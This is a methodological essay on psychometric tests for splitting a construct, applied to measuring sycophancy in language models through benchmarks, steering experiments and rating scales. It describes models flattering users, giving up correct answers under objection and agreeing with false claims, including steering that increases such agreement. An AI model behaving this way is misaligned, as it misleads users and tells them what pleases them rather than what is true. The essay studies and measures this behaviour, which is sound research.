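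The other distinction is between two supposed systems for learning categories. One learns rules that people can put into words, such as "wide stripes go in group A", and the other learns categories that depend on a combination of features, such as the width and tilt of the stripes. Stephens and colleagues reanalyzed 63 data sets from 28 papers that supporters had cited as evidence for two systems. Only ten departed reliably from a single curve, and about three would do so by chance.

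Failing to find a departure doesn't prove there is only one variable. As Stephens and colleagues acknowledge, some of the experiments may have been too small or had too few conditions, and two variables can produce a single curve if they happen to change together.

Ashby and Bamber have a more basic objection, which is mathematical, although Ashby has a stake in the dispute because he helped develop the two-system theory of category learning. A single rising curve rules out a double dissociation but not a single dissociation, and they say the studies were designed to test for single dissociations. This objection is less convincing for 13 of the data sets, because an earlier review by Ashby and a colleague had listed the manipulations used in them as affecting the two kinds of learning in different and often opposite ways. Only one of those 13 departed reliably from a single curve.

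Ashby and Bamber also show that a departure from the curve doesn't prove that there are two systems. In a standard one-system theory of category learning, people divide their attention between width and tilt. Paying more attention to width always helps with a rule about width, but it helps with a rule that combines width and tilt only until attention is evenly divided. After that, paying more attention to width improves the first score and lowers the second, even though only one variable in one system has changed.

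State-trace analysis is therefore a stricter test than ordinary dissociation, but it tests only how many quantities vary, and only if each quantity moves the scores in a constant direction. The team may not need to count mechanisms. If some training halves how often a model gives in but leaves its flattery unchanged, neither score can replace the other when the team evaluates that training. This is a good reason to report both scores, whether or not the model has two mechanisms.

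### Does each part predict something of its own?

Researchers often can't intervene, but they can check whether the parts have different consequences. To do this, they use both parts to predict the same outcome at once. With everything standardized, the weight of part A is:

weight of A = (r_Ay − r_By × r_AB) / (1 − r_AB²)

Here r_Ay and r_By are the correlations of parts A and B with the outcome, and r_AB is the correlation between A and B. The weight estimates how much the outcome changes with A among cases with the same value of B.

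Suppose the true scores for caving in and flattery correlate at .70. Of the two, only caving in leads users to hold false beliefs, and only flattery makes them less willing to apologize after a quarrel, each with a true weight of .50. The test of caving in has a reliability of only .50, and the test of flattery .90.

| Outcome | Part | Observed correlation | Weight before correction | Weight after correction |
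|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Caving in | .35 | .25 | .50 |
| False beliefs | Flattery | .33 | .21 | 0 |
| Unwillingness to apologize | Caving in | .25 | .03 | 0 |
| Unwillingness to apologize | Flattery | .47 | .46 | .50 |

Before correction, flattery seems to cause false beliefs almost as much as caving in does. This happens because the test of caving in is noisy and captures only part of its influence. The two parts correlate, so the flattery test picks up some of the rest. Correcting the correlations for attenuation and then recalculating the weights corrects the error. The example assumes the outcomes are measured perfectly. Researchers can get much the same result by using several tests of each part and extracting what they share.

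In this example, the split is justified even though the parts correlate at .70. A weak correlation is therefore not necessary for a split, nor is it sufficient. But the team would need far more than twenty language models to detect the difference, because with twenty, the margin of error around the uncorrected weights for false beliefs would be about ±.5. The team should also test the difference between the two weights directly, because they may be nearly equal even if only one is statistically significant.

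### Inhibition tasks and students' lives

Von Gunten, Bartholow and Martins (2020), in *Inhibition Tasks Are Not Associated with a Variety of Behaviours*, ran a test like this on self-control. They gave 463 American undergraduates five inhibition tasks, including the Stroop and stop-signal tasks, and three self-control questionnaires. The students reported on 28 outcomes, such as spending, diet, phone use, depression, relationships and grades. The researchers predicted each outcome from what the tasks had in common and what the questionnaires had in common, and included sex, socioeconomic background, fluid intelligence and the tendency to give answers that make a good impression in the same model.

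The questionnaires predicted 21 of the 28 outcomes, all in the expected direction, with an average weight of .28 across all 28. The tasks had an average weight of .00 and predicted only one outcome, in the wrong direction. Students who did better on the tasks reported slightly worse study habits. With 28 tests at the usual cutoff, chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

Noise within the session doesn't explain this result, because the reliabilities of the tasks ranged from .73 to .97, though these may overstate how stable the scores are over weeks. The sample was large enough to give an 84% chance of detecting a weight of .15. The questionnaires had an advantage because the outcomes were also self-reported, and adjusting for participants' wish to look good removes only some of this advantage. But the fluid intelligence test, which is also a task, predicted nine outcomes.

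Earlier studies seemed more favorable to the tasks. In a meta-analysis by Sharma and colleagues, for example, tasks improved the prediction of problems such as substance use, but Von Gunten and colleagues point out that only ten of its 40 studies sampled healthy adults. They also checked 21 studies that an influential review had cited as evidence that executive functions matter in life, and only six linked people's scores on such tasks to life outcomes. Inhibition tasks may still be informative about people with addictions or attention disorders, where the differences are larger.

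The study is also consistent with inhibition being a real ability that seldom matters. People with good self-control report fewer temptations, perhaps because they arrange their lives to avoid them. But calling one part of self-control "inhibition" implies that it does something in people's lives, and the researchers detected no such effect among these students. Until a part predicts something, it is safer to name it after the task that measures it.

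### Separate genetic influences

Differences in DNA are among the causes of psychological traits, so researchers can also ask whether two traits have the same genetic influences. Gustavson, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Executive Function and Impulsivity Predict Distinct Genetic Variance in Internalizing Problems*, compared executive function with impulsivity in this way. They used genome-wide association studies, which test very many DNA variants for links to a trait. Researchers can estimate a genetic correlation from two such studies, even if the studies used entirely different people. The correlation is high if the variants linked to one trait are also linked to the other. Random noise in the measures doesn't systematically lower it, because noise isn't inherited.

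The executive function data came from 427,037 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, who did five tasks, such as repeating numbers backward. The impulsivity data came from about 130,000 people who filled in two questionnaires. Poor executive function and high impulsivity had a genetic correlation of only .13, with a 95% interval from .07 to .20. Gustavson and colleagues left out sensation seeking because it was genetically almost unrelated to several other impulsivity scales.

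They then predicted genetic risk for four groups of problems from three variables in the same model: poor executive function, the general factor in the impulsivity scales, and a specific factor for urgency (acting rashly in strong moods).

| Problems | Poor executive function | General impulsivity | Urgency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, anxiety-related traits and loneliness | .15 | .36 | .55 |
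| Substance use, attention problems and risk-taking | .13 | .55 | No clear link |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | .38 | No clear link | Some link |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia | .22 | −.17 | No clear link |

The most informative row is for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia, where genetic influences associated with poor executive function raise the risk and those associated with impulsivity lower it. The difference in format between tasks and questionnaires would not easily explain these opposite links, though it could explain a low correlation.

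The study has limits. The genetic correlation between executive function and general cognitive ability was .76, so the study may mostly separate impulsivity from intelligence. Some questions about urgency resemble questions about neuroticism, one of the traits in the first row, so Gustavson and colleagues warn that the .55 may be too high. All the data came from people of European ancestry, and the studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia were much smaller than the rest. A genetic correlation also doesn't establish how DNA affects behavior, which may be through school or family life.

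Unlike in the student study, executive tasks predicted some outcomes here. The two sets of results may still be compatible, because these tasks covered more than inhibition, the samples were very large, and the outcomes included severe disorders. Several of the links were also too small for the student study to detect reliably.

### Broad and narrow scores

Gregory Smith, Denis McCarthy and Tamika Zapolski argued in 2009 that a total score over distinct parts is hard to interpret, because two people can get the same total in different ways, and a correlation with the total doesn't show which part is responsible. Suppose a total adds up two uncorrelated parts. The total will correlate with drinking at .28 if one part correlates with drinking at .40 and the other at zero, but also if both parts correlate with it at .20.

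A total score is more misleading when its components have opposite effects, because those effects can cancel out. If we added poor executive function and impulsivity into one score for "poor self-control", the weights from the genetic study imply that the total would correlate only about .04 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia. A researcher who had only the total might conclude that self-control is unrelated to these disorders.

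Defenders of broad constructs reply that many important outcomes are broad too. School grades depend on planning, persistence, attention and not quarreling with teachers. If four such parts correlated at .30 with one another and at .25 with grades, their total would correlate with grades at .36, better than any one part. Weighting the parts separately can't predict worse than the total in the data used to set the weights, but in a small sample the weights will partly fit chance, and the total may predict better for new people. Von Gunten and colleagues also cite research supporting broad scores, in which children's overall self-control predicted their later health, wealth and criminal behavior, even after adjustment for intelligence and family background.

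The genetic study supports both sides. General impulsivity best predicted substance use and risk-taking, and urgency did not clearly improve the prediction. Urgency was better at predicting depression and loneliness. So a school that wants to know which children may need help could reasonably use a total score, while a clinician choosing a treatment needs separate scores for the parts. Researchers testing a theory about causes need them too, at least until they have shown that the parts share those causes.

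If the right level of detail depends on the use, it is less clear what it means to say a construct "really is" several. Ashby and Bamber give the example of a cannonball. Three people agree on every measurement of its flight. The first says the flight is a single process, because Newton's laws explain all of it. The second counts two processes, because the powder and the weight of the ball determine its speed, while the barrel determines its direction. The third also counts two, but means the vertical motion, which gravity changes, and the horizontal motion, which it doesn't.

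None of them is wrong, but splitting isn't just a matter of taste. More powder changes the ball's speed without changing its initial direction, however anyone counts. Likewise, whether a drug reduces urgency but not sensation seeking depends on the drug and the people who take it. The claim that impulsivity "really is" several things is testable when it specifies differences like these. Beyond that, the number of constructs depends on which differences someone needs to track. A gunner sets the powder and the angle separately, and so has good reason to count two.

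## Criteria for studies of language models, with a worked decision

Researchers who test language models have begun to interpret weak correlations. *PARROT* (2025) describes Syco-bench, a benchmark that tests sycophancy in four ways, including whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute and whether it accepts a user's delusions. The tests correlate at less than .3, which could mean that there are several kinds of sycophancy or that the evaluation has blind spots.

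A study should pass seven checks before researchers conclude from it that one model behavior is really several. Most of the checks come from research on people. The parts marked as new, the order of the checks, and the verdicts are untested proposals.

| Check | Minimum report | Verdict if the study fails | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare a prediction | The type of construct, the expected correlation, and whether the claim is about models, checkpoints or prompts | Undecided. If the construct is a composite, it keeps its name | Research on people |
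| 2. Measure reliability | Each test's reliability across parallel sets of questions, in the same models | Undecided until the tests are longer | Research on people; the target of .80 is new |
| 3. Correct the correlation | The corrected correlation and its 95% interval | Undecided if the interval includes .80; one construct if all of it is higher | Research on people; the verdicts are new |
| 4. Use two methods | All correlations among the behaviors, each tested in at least two formats | Undecided, and each score keeps the name of its test | Research on people |
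| 5. Compare with a general factor | How well models with and without a general factor predict new scores | A general factor with specific parts | Research on people; predicting scores for new developers is new |
| 6. Look for separate causes or consequences | The effect of each intervention on every behavior, or what each behavior predicts, with intervals | Undecided; report separate scores but not separate constructs | Research on people; the comparison with spread within one behavior is new |
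| 7. Replicate | The same tests and cutoffs on models from other developers | A finding about the first set of models only | Advice for model research; requiring other developers is new |

### How low must the corrected correlation be?

Organizational researchers often need to show that two questionnaires measure different things, such as job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, recommend estimating the correlation between the two underlying factors, which corrects for measurement error, and then looking at the upper limit of its 95% interval:

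| Upper limit | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below .80 | No evidence of a problem |
| .80 to .90 | Marginal problem |
| .90 to 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or more | Severe problem: the data can't distinguish the two measures |

Because the classification depends on the upper limit rather than the estimate, an estimate of .40 with an upper limit of 1.05 is a severe problem, while an estimate of .70 with an upper limit of .78 passes. For negative correlations, the relevant limit is the lower one, without its minus sign. Classifying by the limit rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the split.

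The cutoffs come from common practice. Rönkkö and Cho found that researchers seldom worried about correlations below .80, nearly always worried about those above .90, and disagreed about those in between. For example, critics called grit redundant because its corrected correlation with conscientiousness was .84. The cutoffs are guidelines, and a good theory of the two constructs can justify different ones.

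Some researchers instead argue that two measures are distinct because their correlation doesn't differ significantly from zero. Rönkkö and Cho reject this standard because distinct constructs may well correlate. Bad data can also easily produce a nonsignificant correlation. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same property with reliabilities of .45 and .55. They should correlate at about .50, but with twelve language models, only a correlation of about .58 or more is significant, so most such studies would find no significant correlation. Noisier tests or fewer models would make this result more likely. Poor data raise the upper limit, however, which makes a split harder to claim.

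Even a low upper limit doesn't prove that there are two constructs. Rönkkö and Cho describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Each shows zero outside its range. Their readings correlate at only about .45, although both measure temperature without random error. Two sycophancy tests could behave the same way if one distinguishes only among the most deferential models and the other only among the least deferential. The team should plot the scores to check. If one score changes only where the other stays at one end of its scale, the tests may be measuring different ranges of one tendency.

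Conversely, biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99 in a population, but they have different causes and consequences. A study that finds clearly separate causes can therefore justify a split even if it fails the third check.

Ruling out even a weak general factor takes much stronger evidence. The team would have to name the smallest corrected correlation it thinks matters, such as .20, and show that the upper limit is below it. If the tests had reliabilities of .80 and .85, this would take at least 142 independent models, even if the observed correlation were zero.

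### Answers are cheap and models are scarce

A language model can answer thousands of questions at little cost. In Contreras's study, models' scores hardly changed from run to run, with correlations of at least .965, but the models' rankings on his direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on his scenarios.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three kinds of reliability: across repeated runs of one prompt, across prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning, and across settings and versions of the model. Setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero does not guarantee reliability, though researchers sometimes assume it does. Answers can still vary between runs, companies may update a model without notice, and the setting does not test the effect of different wording.

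The team should usually correct its correlation using the reliability across parallel sets of questions, because its claim is about how models respond to objections in general. If two tests correlate at .30, and each has a reliability of .97 across runs but .60 across parallel sets, the corrected correlation is .31 using the first figure and .50 using the second.

The team can raise this kind of reliability fairly easily by writing more questions. If its two tests have reliabilities of .45 and .55, making them five times as long should raise these to about .80 and .86. But the team can't create more models, and many existing ones are near-copies of one another. In a study that Kearns describes, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and had 591 left after removing redundant ones. Two similar studies started with only 29 and 77 models.

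Suppose the corrected correlation is .36. The table compares the benefit of using longer tests, which have reliabilities of .80 and .85, with the benefit of testing more models.

| Study | Expected observed correlation | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 models, short tests | .18 | −.39 to 1.02 |
| 60 models, short tests | .18 | −.16 to .83 |
| 30 models, long tests | .30 | −.08 to .72 |
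| 60 models, long tests | .30 | .06 to .62 |

Lengthening the tests lowers the upper limit more than doubling the number of models does, and it is usually much easier. Once the reliabilities are around .80, lengthening the tests further helps little. With 30 models, even perfect tests would lower the upper limit only from .72 to .64. A target of .80 is therefore sensible, and after that the team should look for more models.

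### What counts as an individual?

The number of participants is usually obvious in a study of people, but in a study of language models it depends on the claim. Lin recommends identifying the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. In a comparison of models, this is the model, however many answers each one gives. In a study of how prompts affect one model, it is the prompt condition.

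Treating each model as an individual fits claims about how models differ, such as the claim that a developer can use one sycophancy test in place of another. Lin suggests at least 20 models for statistical methods that estimate variation between models. He recommends that studies with fewer than five describe those models and not generalize to others.

The population that the models represent is less clear. A confidence interval describes what might happen if researchers drew another sample from the same population. Kearns doubts that language models form a stable population, because companies may release only models that do well in internal tests and because the set of available models changes quickly. The team should at least say which models it means, such as "chat models that companies released in 2026", and shouldn't assume its result applies to models with different training.

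Treating checkpoints as individuals fits claims about how behaviors develop during training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on four checkpoints from each of three open models. Each model's four checkpoints come from one training run, so the study has only three independent cases. Between the first two checkpoints, one sycophancy score fell and the other two rose in all three models. This consistency is more informative than a correlation over all twelve checkpoints would be. But the researchers had to prompt and filter the earliest checkpoints differently, which could explain part of the change.

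A team could also give one model 200 system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, and treat each as an individual. The correlation would depend heavily on which prompts the team chose. If half told the model to be agreeable and half told it to be blunt, both sycophancy scores would probably rise and fall together. If each prompt concerned only one of the two sycophantic behaviors, the correlation could be near zero. The team should therefore use system prompts from real products and limit its claim to how such instructions affect that model.

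*AI Psychometrics* (2026) examined responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. Measures that should agree did so in every model except LLaMA-2, and measures of different constructs were distinguishable in all four. These results concern patterns within each model's responses, so they do not show whether a model that scores higher than others on one measure also scores higher on another.

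### When item-level data can help

A team that keeps models' answers to individual questions, rather than only their total scores, can calculate reliability from different halves of a test, examine correlations across prompts within each model, and find questions that don't work as intended. A common way to find such questions is to correlate models' scores on each question with their totals on all the others. A correlation near zero or below can mean that the question is ambiguous, has the wrong answer key or measures something else.

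*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from a test of basic deduction. One question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by how models did on them. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" formed one group, and 326 of the 332 questions with the answer "wolf" were in another. The models' scores therefore partly reflected a preference for naming certain animals. A researcher who saw only these groups might have concluded that the test measured several kinds of deduction.

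If the team drops every question that correlates poorly with the rest, the test will seem more unitary because the evidence against that has been removed. The team should set the rule for removal in advance and apply it using different models from those in the main analysis.

Item-level data don't solve the shortage of models. OpenEval, the collection that the same paper presents, contains more than 10.7 million responses from only 444 distinct models, with 11 to 252 models per data set. More responses per model make each score more precise, but they can't show how a new developer's model would behave.

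### Two studies of the same tests

Suppose the team declares in advance that sycophancy is a common cause, that its claim is about differences between chat models, and that it will consider a split only if the upper limit is below .80. The team then gives its two tests to 30 models. The scores correlate at .18, and their reliabilities, estimated from parallel sets of questions, are .45 and .55.

1. The square root of .45 × .55 is about .50. Dividing .18 by this gives a corrected correlation of .36.
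2. To get the interval, the team converts .18 to a z of .182. The standard error is 1 / √27, or .192. The 95% interval for the observed correlation therefore runs from −.19 to .51.
3. Dividing both ends by the unrounded square root, .497, gives −.39 to 1.02.

The upper limit is above 1, so the data are consistent with the two tests measuring exactly the same thing, but also with no relation or a moderate negative one. The correct verdict is therefore "undecided", although a careless team might report the nonsignificant observed correlation (p = .34) as evidence for two constructs.

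The team then makes both tests about five times as long and adds another 30 models. The reliabilities rise to .80 and .85, and scores on the two tests correlate at .20 across the 60 models. The square root of .80 × .85 is .825, so the corrected correlation is .24. The interval runs from −.06 to .43 for the observed correlation and from −.07 to .52 for the corrected one.

The observed correlation has hardly changed, but the team can now conclude that the tests don't measure a single undivided trait, because the interval's upper limit is .52. A weak general factor is still possible. If it affected both tests equally, a corrected correlation of .24 would mean that it accounted for 24% of the repeatable variance in each, though the interval allows anything from none to about half.

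The original prediction, that sycophancy accounts for at least half of the total variance in each test, also fails. It required an observed correlation of at least .50, but its interval ends at .43. The weaker claim that sycophancy accounts for half of the repeatable variance requires a corrected correlation of .50, which is just inside the corrected interval.

These calculations assume that the models are independent and the reliabilities are known exactly. Neither is true, so the team should check how much this matters. If both reliabilities were .70, the upper limit would be .62. Even if many of the models were near-copies, the limit would be below .80 as long as the 60 models were equivalent to at least 15 independent ones. The conclusion about an undivided trait is therefore fairly safe.

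A bootstrap would give a better interval. It resamples whole developers and recalculates both the reliabilities and the corrected correlation each time. Rönkkö and Cho report that one type of bootstrap works well for corrected correlations, though they prefer to estimate the correlation between factors directly.

### Adding a second method

The 60-model study still confounds behavior with format, because its factual test is multiple choice and its quarrels test uses free text. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a finding that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. The correlations would stay the same if format changed every model's score by the same amount, but the team can't assume it does.

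It therefore writes a free-text version of the factual test and a multiple-choice version of the quarrels test. Here are two possible results, after correction for unreliability:

| Tests | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Same behavior, different formats | .75 | .30 |
| Different behaviors, same format | .35 | .70 |
| Different behaviors, different formats | .24 | .24 |

If the behaviors load equally on their tests and the formats are unrelated, dividing the last row by the first estimates the correlation between the behaviors themselves. Result A gives .24 / .75 = .32, so the different formats don't explain most of the disagreement and the case for a split is stronger. Result B gives .24 / .30 = .80. The two behaviors may then be nearly the same, and the weak correlation comes mostly from the formats.

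Result B would also be imprecise. With 60 models, the interval around the .30 would run from about −.01 to .57, so the .80 would be only a rough estimate. The team would have to improve the tests before deciding.

### Testing for a general factor

After result A, the team has evidence of two distinguishable behaviors, but one correlation can't show whether a general factor influences both. To find out, the team needs to measure more behaviors, such as accepting a false premise or repeating a user's political opinions.

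Three measures are enough for a simple test of a single common cause. If their loadings on that cause are a, b and c, and none is negative, the correlations are ab, bc and ac. The product of the first two is ac × b², which can't be larger than ac because b² is at most 1. So no correlation can be smaller than the product of the other two.

Contreras applied this test to his three measures of responsiveness. The model judges' ratings correlated at .53 with self-descriptions and at .59 with human ratings. The product of these two correlations is about .31, but self-descriptions and human ratings correlated at only .18. The difference seems to count against a single cause, but its 95% interval included zero, so he couldn't reject a single cause with 25 models.

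With enough behaviors, the team can compare a factor model that has a general factor with one that has only separate factors. It should fit both to data from some developers' language models and test which better predicts the scores of other developers' models. For each new language model, it could estimate the factors from half of the tests and predict the scores on the rest. Fitting chance patterns helps a flexible factor model much less in this comparison than in one based on fit to the original data.

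If the team finds a general factor, it still has to work out what the factor represents. Kearns reports that in Ilić and Gignac's study, a general factor explained about 66% of the variance in capability benchmarks, and model size explained a quarter of the variance in that factor. The team should therefore check how closely any general factor in its own tests correlates with model size.

### Adding an intervention

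Suppose the team retrains copies of twelve open models. One copy of each learns to keep correct answers when users object, and another learns to judge quarrels fairly. Neither copy sees any examples of the other behavior. The average scores are:

| Copy | Gives up correct answers | Takes the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 50% |
| Trained on factual objections | 20% | 49% |
| Trained on quarrels | 39% | 30% |

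The copies trained on factual objections give in less than the copies trained on quarrels, but they take the user's side more. A single tendency that moves both scores in the same direction couldn't produce this pattern.

Such an experiment needs fewer models than a correlation does, because the team compares each model with a copy of itself. If the change in a score has a standard deviation of 8 points across the twelve models, the 95% interval around the average change is about ±5 points. With twelve models, the interval around a correlation of .20 would run from −.42 to .69. The team should also report the interval for the behavior that seems unchanged, since an average change of 1 ± 5 points doesn't rule out a small effect.

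A double dissociation is weaker evidence for separate constructs in language models than in patients with brain damage, because developers can train a model to do almost anything. They could train one model to flatter cat owners but not dog owners, and another to do the reverse. The two models would show a double dissociation, but that wouldn't justify treating flattery of cat owners and flattery of dog owners as separate constructs.

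The team can deal with this by checking how far the effect of its training spreads. It could train models on objections to geography answers, then test them on objections to history answers and on quarrels. If the rate of giving in on history falls by 18 points and the rate of taking sides in quarrels falls by one, the training spreads within one behavior but hardly to the other, which would be good evidence for a split. If neither rate changes, the training taught the models only a narrow habit about geography, and the team has learned little about sycophancy.

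The two behaviors could still share some causes. If a third kind of training, such as rewarding models for pleasing users, raises both scores, the best verdict is a general factor with specific parts.

### Replicating on new models

Lin recommends that independent teams repeat model studies on other model families and later versions. To support splitting a construct, the new sample should also include developers missing from the first, since a pattern could come from a few companies' training methods. The tests, scoring and cutoffs should stay the same. But developers may have trained newer models on the published questions, so the first team should keep one parallel set of questions secret for the replication.

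If the upper limit is again below .80 and the effects of training spread the same way, the result probably doesn't depend on the first set of models. If not, the first study may have been wrong, or developers may have changed how they train models. Running the secret questions on the original 60 models, if they are still available, can help distinguish these explanations. If the old models show the old pattern and the new ones don't, the split was real but applies only to the earlier models.

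## How the evidence on sycophancy and refusal meets the criteria

Unlike the worked example with 60 models, much of the published research on sycophancy and refusal examines the internal workings of a few models instead of correlating the scores of many. Such studies can show whether two behaviors arise in the same way within a model, but not whether models that do well on one test also do well on another.

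### Directions inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, its state at a given point in the text is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To find an activation direction for praise, researchers average the activations for replies that contain praise and subtract the average for replies that don't. In steering, they add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes. If the model then praises users more, the direction affects praise rather than only correlating with it.

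Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity:

cosine = sum of the products of matching numbers / (length of the first × length of the second)

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = .96. Two random directions, each a list of 4,000 numbers, nearly always have a cosine between −.05 and .05, so even a cosine of .4 is far larger than chance would produce. A cosine compares two directions in one model, so it should not be read as a correlation between two tests, which is calculated from the scores of many models.

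### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used these methods to separate agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that repeats the 5 is agreeing with a false claim. Repeating a user's correct answer of 6 would be agreement with a true claim. Calling the user brilliant is an example of exaggerated praise. The researchers introduced the users as professors, so that praise for simple subtraction couldn't be sincere.

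The researchers built nine sets of questions about arithmetic, cities, Spanish words and other facts. To avoid mistaking ignorance for deference, they kept only questions that a model reliably answered correctly without pressure. They also varied praise and the truth of the user's claim independently, so that praise and agreement weren't correlated in the examples.

In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about .99. They diverged from around layer 10, and their cosine fell to about .07 by layer 25 before rising somewhat from layer 30. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below .2 throughout. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI.

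Noise doesn't explain such low cosines. In one of Meta's models, directions estimated from arithmetic and from general facts had a cosine of .68. If we treat this as a reliability and correct for it, the .07 rises to .10 (.07 / .68) and the upper limit of .2 for praise rises to .29.

The split between the two kinds of agreement has a simpler explanation than two separate mechanisms. Suppose the activations contain two features at right angles, one for whether the reply agrees with the user (of size a) and one for whether the user's claim is true (of size t). If agreement and disagreement with true and false claims are equally common in the data, the direction for agreeing with true claims is proportional to (a, t) and the direction for agreeing with false claims to (a, −t). Their cosine is:

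(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

The cosine is 1 when the model represents only agreement, because t is then zero, and 0 when the two features are equally large. We would therefore see a drop from .99 to .07 if the model first represented agreement and later also represented truth, and it could still have a single tendency to agree.

The researchers also removed one behavior's directions from the activations and could still detect the other behaviors in the later layers. If the directions are at right angles, this would happen under either explanation.

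### What steering changed

The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points:

| Language model | Steered behavior | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Agreement with true claims | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
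| Qwen3-4B | Agreement with false claims | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agreement with true claims | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with true claims | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that all three behaviors can be steered independently, but these figures don't establish that for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the models agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered agreement with false claims upward, when agreement with true claims couldn't rise any further, and steered agreement with true claims downward, when agreement with false claims could barely fall. Raising or lowering a single general tendency to agree would have produced the same selective changes.

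The evidence on praise is better, because agreement with false claims had plenty of room to rise when the researchers increased praise. It hardly changed in the two Qwen models, but Llama is a partial exception. In Llama, steering praise changed one of the agreement behaviors by 7.9 points on average, more than the 7.1-point change in agreement with false claims when the researchers steered that behavior directly. Steering praise still changed praise five times as much as it changed the agreement behavior, so the steering was selective, but the behaviors weren't fully independent.

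The tests for agreement and praise differ in format as well as in the behavior they measure, which may also matter here. The researchers measured agreement from answers to factual questions, but they measured praise by making the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective.

A harder test avoids floor and ceiling effects. It used questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies under Denver's airport, and did not filter them by whether the model knew the answers. Qwen3-30B agreed with users' false claims in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. Steering along the false-agreement direction lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 percentage points or raised it by 2.9, depending on the sign of the steering, and changed agreement with true claims by at most 0.2. Steering along the true-agreement direction lowered agreement with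 true claims by 0.9 points or raised it by 2.9, and changed agreement with false claims by at most 0.9.

This is a double dissociation if it holds up, but the effects are small. With 2,451 questions, the margin of error for a change from 49.8% is almost ±3 points if we treat the two runs as independent. Comparing the same questions before and after steering would narrow that margin.

The researchers also tested longer conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief. Steering Qwen3-30B toward agreement with false claims made it agree with the user 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward agreement with true claims. The number of times the model reversed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither kind of steering changed the model's praise.

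Earlier studies had steered "sycophancy" as a whole. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this can work even if sycophancy has separate parts, because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for each part and can shift several behaviors at once. Successful steering along one direction therefore doesn't prove that a behavior is unitary.

### From mechanisms to differences between models

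Scores for two behaviors can be correlated across models even if the behaviors have separate mechanisms. If some developers reward their models heavily for pleasing users, those models may agree with users more and praise them more than other models do, even though an engineer could change either behavior alone.

The steering study gives fairly good evidence that agreement and praise are separable within some models. That is enough to reject the claim that one internal setting controls all sycophancy, and reason enough to measure both behaviors after trying to reduce either one. The study doesn't rule out a general factor across models, because it didn't correlate the behaviors across models, and its three models would have been far too few for that.

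The correlations below .3 in Syco-bench are between scores on different tests, but they cannot support splitting the construct without reliabilities for the tests and confidence intervals for the correlations.

### How people rate conversations

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it finds an overall construct behind three facets. Across three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The first study explored a larger set of questions, so the evidence for the final structure comes from the 586 people in the other two. The final eight questions measure uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement.

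In the third study, the three factors correlated at .44 to .58, and a one-factor model fit much worse. Omega-hierarchical, the general factor's share of the variance in total scores, was .70 in the second study and .61 in the third. The total score is therefore a moderately good measure of the general factor, but the facets still differ. For instance, obsequiousness correlated negatively with trust in the chatbot in both studies (−.26 and −.34).

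This would support a general factor with specific parts, but only for ratings of conversations. People who see more flattery in a conversation also tend to see more uncritical agreement in it. Some of that correlation may come from the raters, since a suspicious person may rate a chatbot badly on everything. We can't tell from these ratings whether the models that flatter most also agree most.

Part of the correlation also came from the study design. The researchers told the chatbot to be agreeable and flattering in about half of the conversations and told it to challenge the user in the rest. In the second study, the two kinds of chatbot differed by 2.17 standard deviations in rated agreement and by 1.85 in obsequiousness. With equal groups, a difference of d standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of d / √(d² + 4) with the type of chatbot, which gives .74 for agreement and .68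 for obsequiousness.

These differences alone would make the two facets correlate at .74 × .68 = .50, and the observed correlation was .61. We can use the formula for a partial correlation to estimate the relation among conversations with the same type of chatbot:

(.61 − .50) / √((1 − .74²) × (1 − .68²)) = about .22

The same calculation for the third study gives about .27. Correcting for unreliable ratings would raise both values somewhat. Still, much of the general factor seems to come from instructions that changed agreement and flattery together.

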